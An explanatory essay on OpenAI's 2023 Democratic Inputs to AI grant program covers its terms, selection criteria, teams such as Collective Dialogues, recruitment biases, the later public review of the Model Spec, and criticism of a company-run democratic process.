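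The deeper disagreement is about organized groups. OpenAI had warned applicants about special interest groups, whereas Farrell thinks ordinary people get power only through organized interests. OpenAI had spoken to Margaret Levi, who knew his side of the argument. It thanked her in the announcement, and she co-wrote the book on dockworkers' unions that Farrell cited.

Farrell's model seems best suited to questions about jobs and money. Actors know whom they are bargaining with and can stop work. Someone photographed by a stranger has no union and nothing to withhold, and the same is true of most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort. Patient groups or privacy campaigners could speak for some of them, but someone would have to choose which groups to include. Selecting a panel by lottery avoids that problem, though the panel has no power base of its own.

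### "Market research"

According to Moats and Ganguly, Marci Harris of the civic technology organization PopVox said at a conference in London that a process is by definition not democratic unless it is binding. She said that without something at stake, these exercises are "market research".

This definition is too strict, because most people would call advisory referendums and advisory citizens' assemblies democratic. But voters can remove a government that ignores them, and they can't remove OpenAI's board. The comparison with market research is therefore fair about the public's power, but less fair about openness. Companies usually keep their market research private, while OpenAI required the teams it funded to publish their findings, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did.

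There is also a good case for testing a process before anyone is bound by it. Ovadya and colleagues argue that if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate, a binding commitment can lock in a poor decision. In its January 2024 review of the grants, OpenAI reported that many teams found public opinion changing frequently, even from day to day, which makes it hard to say which day's answer should be binding. Participants in the Collective Dialogues project seem to have recognized this difficulty, since on average 85 percent of them supported a clause calling for regular updates to whatever policy they chose.

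This case supports a delay, but not an indefinite one. Ovadya and colleagues point out that a binding decision can expire after a set time or when a condition is met. OpenAI could have promised to follow one panel's rule on pictures of unspecified CEOs for six months, at little risk to anyone. It set no date or condition for moving beyond advice, so nobody could later show that "for now" had lasted too long.

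### From the grants to the Model Spec

OpenAI said it would use the experiments as the basis for "a more global, and more ambitious process". In January 2024 it formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. When VentureBeat interviewed Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee that month, they were the team's only members, and it was looking for two more. Eloundou admitted that many people would call the goal a "moonshot".

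Most of the grantees who spoke to Moats and Ganguly were happy with the program and said OpenAI hadn't tried to steer their work after funding it. Many also felt that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI had said from the start that the answers were secondary, so it would be worse if it had ignored the methods. But it did invite some of the teams to collaborate afterward, apparently including members of the Case Law and Collective Dialogues teams.

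The most substantial follow-up came in August 2025, when OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

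People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks, because OpenAI chose the prompts and had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than because of what the Model Spec said.

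OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model proposed revisions and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against people's written reasons. The researcher did better on subtle points, such as noticing that participants would want the assistant to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy and product plans, and adopted some of them.

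OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the party or politician, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. This made an existing rule clearer. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have gone further:

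- Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but put it off until it had done more work on safeguards.

The refusal on political targeting is defensible because participants judged one response at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless even though ten million would not. But a deliberative process is meant to bring up this kind of consideration, and OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again.

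The exercise was in some ways less democratic than the grant projects by OpenAI's 2023 definition. Participants ranked responses individually and, as Hitzig and colleagues explain, never saw the criteria others had written. They also didn't vote on the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might have misread their wishes. But their answers influenced a document that OpenAI uses to train its models, which its 2023 call had not promised to any team. The exercise is clearly L1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. L2 would have required OpenAI to set its grounds for rejecting proposals before it saw them.

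OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Public input was therefore least likely to change the hard bounds, although OpenAI had said in February 2023 that people should decide these collectively.

### What OpenAI said in 2026

OpenAI's language about democracy became stronger in 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society, not AI labs alone, must make key decisions about AI "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles". He didn't describe a process for making these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published a month earlier, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from a range of departments approve the final text. Public input is one of several sources of ideas.

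By June 2026, OpenAI was arguing that elected governments should have the power to bind companies. In a proposal for federal law quoted by MLex (2026), it wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published the same day supports federal testing of the most capable models and laws on reporting catastrophic risks. It doesn't propose letting citizens' panels make binding decisions about model behavior.

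Leaving the binding decisions to legislatures partly answers Farrell, since legislatures can compel a company and organized groups can pressure legislators. Companies can pressure legislators too. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* argued that a deep gap separated OpenAI's democratic language from its lobbying record.

Legislators may end up deciding some of the 2023 questions. In its agenda, OpenAI supports legal safeguards for teenagers who use chatbots, including crisis procedures and protection against manipulative conversations. These safeguards would settle part of the question about emotional support. For adults, the staff who approve the Model Spec still decide most of that question.

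## Grant terms, selection criteria and first reactions

OpenAI did not require applicants to have a background in AI or social science. They had to describe their team, the policy question they had chosen, their proposed tool, and their plan for running and evaluating the process. OpenAI gave them this timetable:

- 25 May 2023: the call opens.
- 24 June: applications close at 9 p.m. Pacific time.
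- 14 July: OpenAI notifies the winners.
- 20 October: each team publishes a complete report on its working prototype and results.

Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and release any code or other intellectual property it developed for the project under an open-source license.

Applicants had 30 days to apply, but Harvard's researchers had only 22 because the university's listing, *OpenAI, Inc. Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), set an internal deadline of 16 June. The winners then had 14 weeks to build a tool, recruit people, run the process and write it up. Konya and colleagues, the Collective Dialogues team, completed three full runs in about that time. Other teams may have needed longer, since the Ubuntu-AI entry in the program's code repository (OpenAI, 2023) links to an interim report.

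A team with no other funding had at most $200 for each of its 500 participants to cover staff, software, recruitment and any payment to participants. That practically ruled out a traditional citizens' assembly, which Konya and colleagues note can take months to organize and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Online text discussions were well within the budget. Konya's team recruited 4,700 participants over three runs for $31,195, or less than $7 each, and about 90 percent of them finished.

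The open-source rule applied only to what a team developed for the project. Konya's team published its code and data, but it held its discussions on Remesh, an existing commercial platform that Konya had co-founded. Anyone who wanted to repeat the process would still need access to Remesh or something similar.

### The eight review factors

OpenAI listed eight factors for judging applications and gave them no weights. The examples in the last column below are illustrations, not OpenAI's requirements.

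| Factor | What OpenAI wanted | What an applicant might show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures of how well the method works, such as participant satisfaction or changes in polarization | A survey before and after the discussion, with the target set in advance |
| Robustness | Ways to prevent or deal with trolling and fake accounts | A limit of one account per person, and a trial with planted fakes |
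| Inclusiveness and representativeness | Ways to include people of varied backgrounds and familiarity with AI | Recruitment quotas, and help for people who rarely go online |
| Empowerment of minority opinions | A hearing for unpopular views, and influence for small groups on matters of great concern to them | A voting rule under which a small group can change the result |
| Effective moderation | Varied viewpoints, a way to separate useful comments from irrelevant ones, and protection against moderators' biases | Published rules for removing comments, and a second person to review removals |
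| Scalability | A process that people can take part in virtually | Evidence that a method for 500 people would also work for 50,000 |
| Actionability | Results that someone can act on | A sample policy specific enough to test in a model |
| Legibility | A process that is easy to understand and trust | A short explanation that participants can repeat correctly |

The list of factors leaves out some of what OpenAI had asked for elsewhere in the announcement. OpenAI had warned about badly informed participants and defined a democratic process partly by deliberation, but no factor covers how people would learn about the issue or directly measures the quality of their discussion. A good opinion poll could do well on evaluation, robustness, representativeness, scalability and legibility without any discussion among participants. Reviewers could still have rejected such a poll under OpenAI's definition,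 but the factors alone gave them little reason to.

### Where the factors conflict

OpenAI emphasized processes that people could join from anywhere, and it acknowledged that this "might sacrifice some benefits associated with in-person discussions". It did not specify which benefits, but Konya and colleagues identify one that their own process lacked. Participants exchanged only text through the platform, so they never got to know one another. The team chose this to reduce personal bias.

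Some of its sessions were also asynchronous, meaning people took part whenever it suited them. These were easier to organize than live ones, but participants couldn't see how many others agreed with them. If a moderator thought of a better question halfway through, only the people who came later would get it.

There is some evidence that people changed their minds anyway. The team asked participants before and after the first two dialogues of each run whether the public had insights useful for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. In the third dialogue, support for a policy rose after people had gone through it clause by clause. These results show that the sessions affected participants, but not that text can replace a conversation. Participants could gain confidence in the public without changing their views on vaccines or war,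 and close reading alone could raise support for a policy.

Scale also makes moderation harder. Each run produced about 5,000 text answers and nearly 100,000 votes, so software did much of the sorting. The facilitators still decided what to teach participants, what to ask them, which draft clauses to keep and which experts to consult, and they found the experts through their personal networks. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or ignorant facilitator could damage the legitimacy of the whole process, and they suggest standard procedures and extensive transparency. Either would help, but a standard procedure would also repeat its designers' choices in every run.

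Methods that handle large numbers of participants can be hard to explain. In Konya's dialogues, each person voted on only a small fraction of the answers, and software estimated their votes on the rest. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), the paper behind another funded project, combines language models with the mathematical theory of voting. Ordinary voting theory starts from a short, fixed list of options, which suits an election but not an open question such as how far personalization should go. The team's method condenses many free-text opinions into a short list of statements with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation. To check the result, a participant would have to follow a proof and trust a language model's work.

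In its January 2024 review, OpenAI reported that some participants were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how a process used it. Konya's team found that people still saw its process as trustworthy when it combined AI with other steps, such as expert selection of clauses and a final vote. About 75 percent of its participants tended to trust the process, and 87 percent tended to find it enjoyable or meaningful. These figures would have helped an applicant on evaluation, since OpenAI had suggested satisfaction as a measure, but they are weak evidence on legibility because people can trust a process they don't understand.

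Robustness can conflict with inclusiveness. A team can keep out fake accounts by checking phone numbers or identity documents, but this also excludes people who don't have them. It may also deter people who are afraid to be identified. One of OpenAI's suggested questions concerned LGBTQ rights in places where law or custom opposes them, and people there may have good reason not to give their names.

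A large group may also struggle to write a policy that is specific enough to use. The vaccine guidelines from Konya's team included one usable rule, to prefer medical journals when they contradict a pharmaceutical company. But Konya and colleagues concede that a policy often needs tighter definitions and more careful treatment of unusual cases than their process produced. Experts or company staff could do this work after the vote, but a small change in a definition can change whom a rule affects, so the more they do, the less of the policy the public has decided.

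### How OpenAI chose the teams

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for ten grants. The timetable allowed 20 days to review them, or about 50 applications a day. According to OpenAI, a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners. Far more than ten teams were qualified, and the committee chose a group with varied backgrounds and approaches. The winning teams had members from 12 countries and included lawyers, journalists, peace-building specialists and machine learning researchers.

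Choosing for variety made sense because OpenAI wanted to compare methods. It also means the winners weren't necessarily the ten best applicants on the eight factors. If Moats and Ganguly are right that almost all the projects were variations on Polis, the methods varied less than the people did.

According to the copy in *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか*, the announcement named three people as its "application advisory committee": Colin Megill, Hélène Landemore and Aviv Ovadya, who was then at the Berkman Klein Center. They were probably among the outside experts on the selection committee, but OpenAI's review doesn't name the committee's members. All three were well qualified, and two had helped create methods that OpenAI listed as inspirations. Megill had co-founded Polis, and Ovadya had written a paper on collective response systems. An applicant who proposed something very different would have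 been asking these two to look beyond their own work.

Two people whom OpenAI thanked in the announcement later worked with funded teams. The OpenAI repository lists Ariel Procaccia, who was not on the advisory committee, as a member of the Generative Social Choice team. Ovadya, who was on the committee, is a co-author of the Collective Dialogues report, in which Konya and colleagues credit him with advice on "process design and implementation". The repository doesn't list him as a team member, and the report doesn't give the date he began helping, which may have been after the selection. Neither document contains evidence that either man influenced the choice of his own team. Few people specialize in this subject, so some overlap was likely, but the announcement included no rule for handling it.

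After selecting the teams, OpenAI gave them practical support. It also encouraged them to describe their methods in a common format, using "process cards" and "run reports", so that they could more easily use each other's work. In September the teams presented their prototypes to one another, OpenAI staff and researchers from other AI labs and universities.

### Who the teams could reach

Recruiting participants was one of the teams' hardest tasks. Some teams' online samples leaned toward AI optimists, and OpenAI said most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, the gap between those with good access to digital technology and those without it.

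OpenAI's preference for virtual processes probably made this problem worse. Suppose 40 percent of a population is optimistic about AI, and a proposed rule has the support of 90 percent of the optimists and 60 percent of everyone else. True support is 72 percent, but if an online sample is 60 percent optimists, the team will measure 78 percent. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not this bias. Balancing the sample by age or party may not help either, because optimists could still be overrepresented within each group.

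Meeting people in person solved only part of the problem. A team from the Philippine news organization Rappler held discussions both online and face to face, but had trouble transcribing them because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked less well in languages such as Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. If the software transcribes some speakers less accurately than others, the results may distort their views.

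### The press and the dispute with the EU

Greg Bensinger of Reuters, reporting on the launch that day, wrote that the grants "would not fund that much AI research". He said salaries for AI engineers and similar staff easily exceeded $100,000 and could exceed $300,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was paying for trials of public consultation and many of the eventual winners were academics. But it shows how little skilled labor a team could buy. One engineer at $300,000 a year would have cost about $81,000 for the 14 weeks, leaving $38 of the grant for each of the 500 participants.

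Bensinger also noted that OpenAI had been calling for AI regulation while threatening to leave the European Union over its proposed rules. On Wednesday 24 May, the day before the launch, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but could "cease operating" there if it was unable to (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Reuters (2023) quoted him as saying that the current draft "would be over-regulating", though he had heard it was going to be "pulled back". One provision would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to develop systems like ChatGPT.

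EU lawmakers criticized the remarks, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. Altman withdrew the threat on Friday 26 May, as Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) reported. DW (2023) quoted his tweet that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. The grants therefore launched in the two days between the threat and its withdrawal. The South China Morning Post connected the grants to the threat in its headline for the Reuters story, *OpenAI offers US$100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance*, which continued "after CEO threatened to pull out of EU over regulation".

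SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers grants for democratic experiments in AI system rules* (2023) called the timing "interesting" for another reason. On 16 May Altman had told a US Senate hearing that companies should test AI models before release and publish the results, and that the most sophisticated models might need a license or registration. SiliconANGLE acknowledged that OpenAI might have been preparing the program for some time. It almost certainly had been, so the grants weren't a hasty response to the dispute in Europe.

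Altman's two positions are also easier to reconcile than the headline suggests, since a company can favor regulation and oppose a particular draft, and the grants covered only what the law left open. But the EU could pass a law that forced OpenAI to comply or leave the market, and a panel funded by one of the grants had no such power over the company.

### Should a company run the process?

The grants drew many applications. The few early online comments were friendly, and one person who was busy with a startup offered to help with someone else's application. Others who worked on public participation were more suspicious of OpenAI.

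Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*, an opinion piece from later in 2023, welcomed democratic experiments by companies in general but objected to this one. It argued that a company should not commission and fund a democratic process to regulate its own industry, any more than an oil company should. Even if the sponsor leaves the discussions alone, someone has to choose the questions. The piece said OpenAI's list of questions omitted transparency, the copyright of training data and the use of resources, all among the subjects on which OpenAI was most criticized. It argued that a parliament or government should start any process meant to produce enforceable rules, and suggested that company-run processes on such matters were a new form of lobbying.

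The objection about the questions is strong. Applicants could write their own, but only about model behavior. They could ask the public what ChatGPT should say about a politician, but a question about whose books OpenAI could use to train it would have been out of scope. Copyright in training data was also one of the subjects of the EU draft that Altman had called over-regulation. The wish to run A/B tests explains the narrow scope without any bad motive, but the public still could not advise on that subject.

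The charge of lobbying is harder to support. OpenAI had said that its efforts were no substitute for government regulation, and the call produced no set of public demands that the company could take to legislators. OpenAI was also not alone in trying the approach. That June, as Democracy Technologies noted, Meta published the results of public deliberations on bullying and harassment run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and also described them as complementary to public regulation.

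The piece also suggested that companies would be more credible if they used these methods on their own internal decisions. It gave the example of asking OpenAI's users and employees whether the company should outsource the labeling of toxic content to low-paid workers in Kenya. OpenAI could have acted on the answer without waiting for any government, but unlike most of the questions on OpenAI's list, this one could have directly raised the company's costs.
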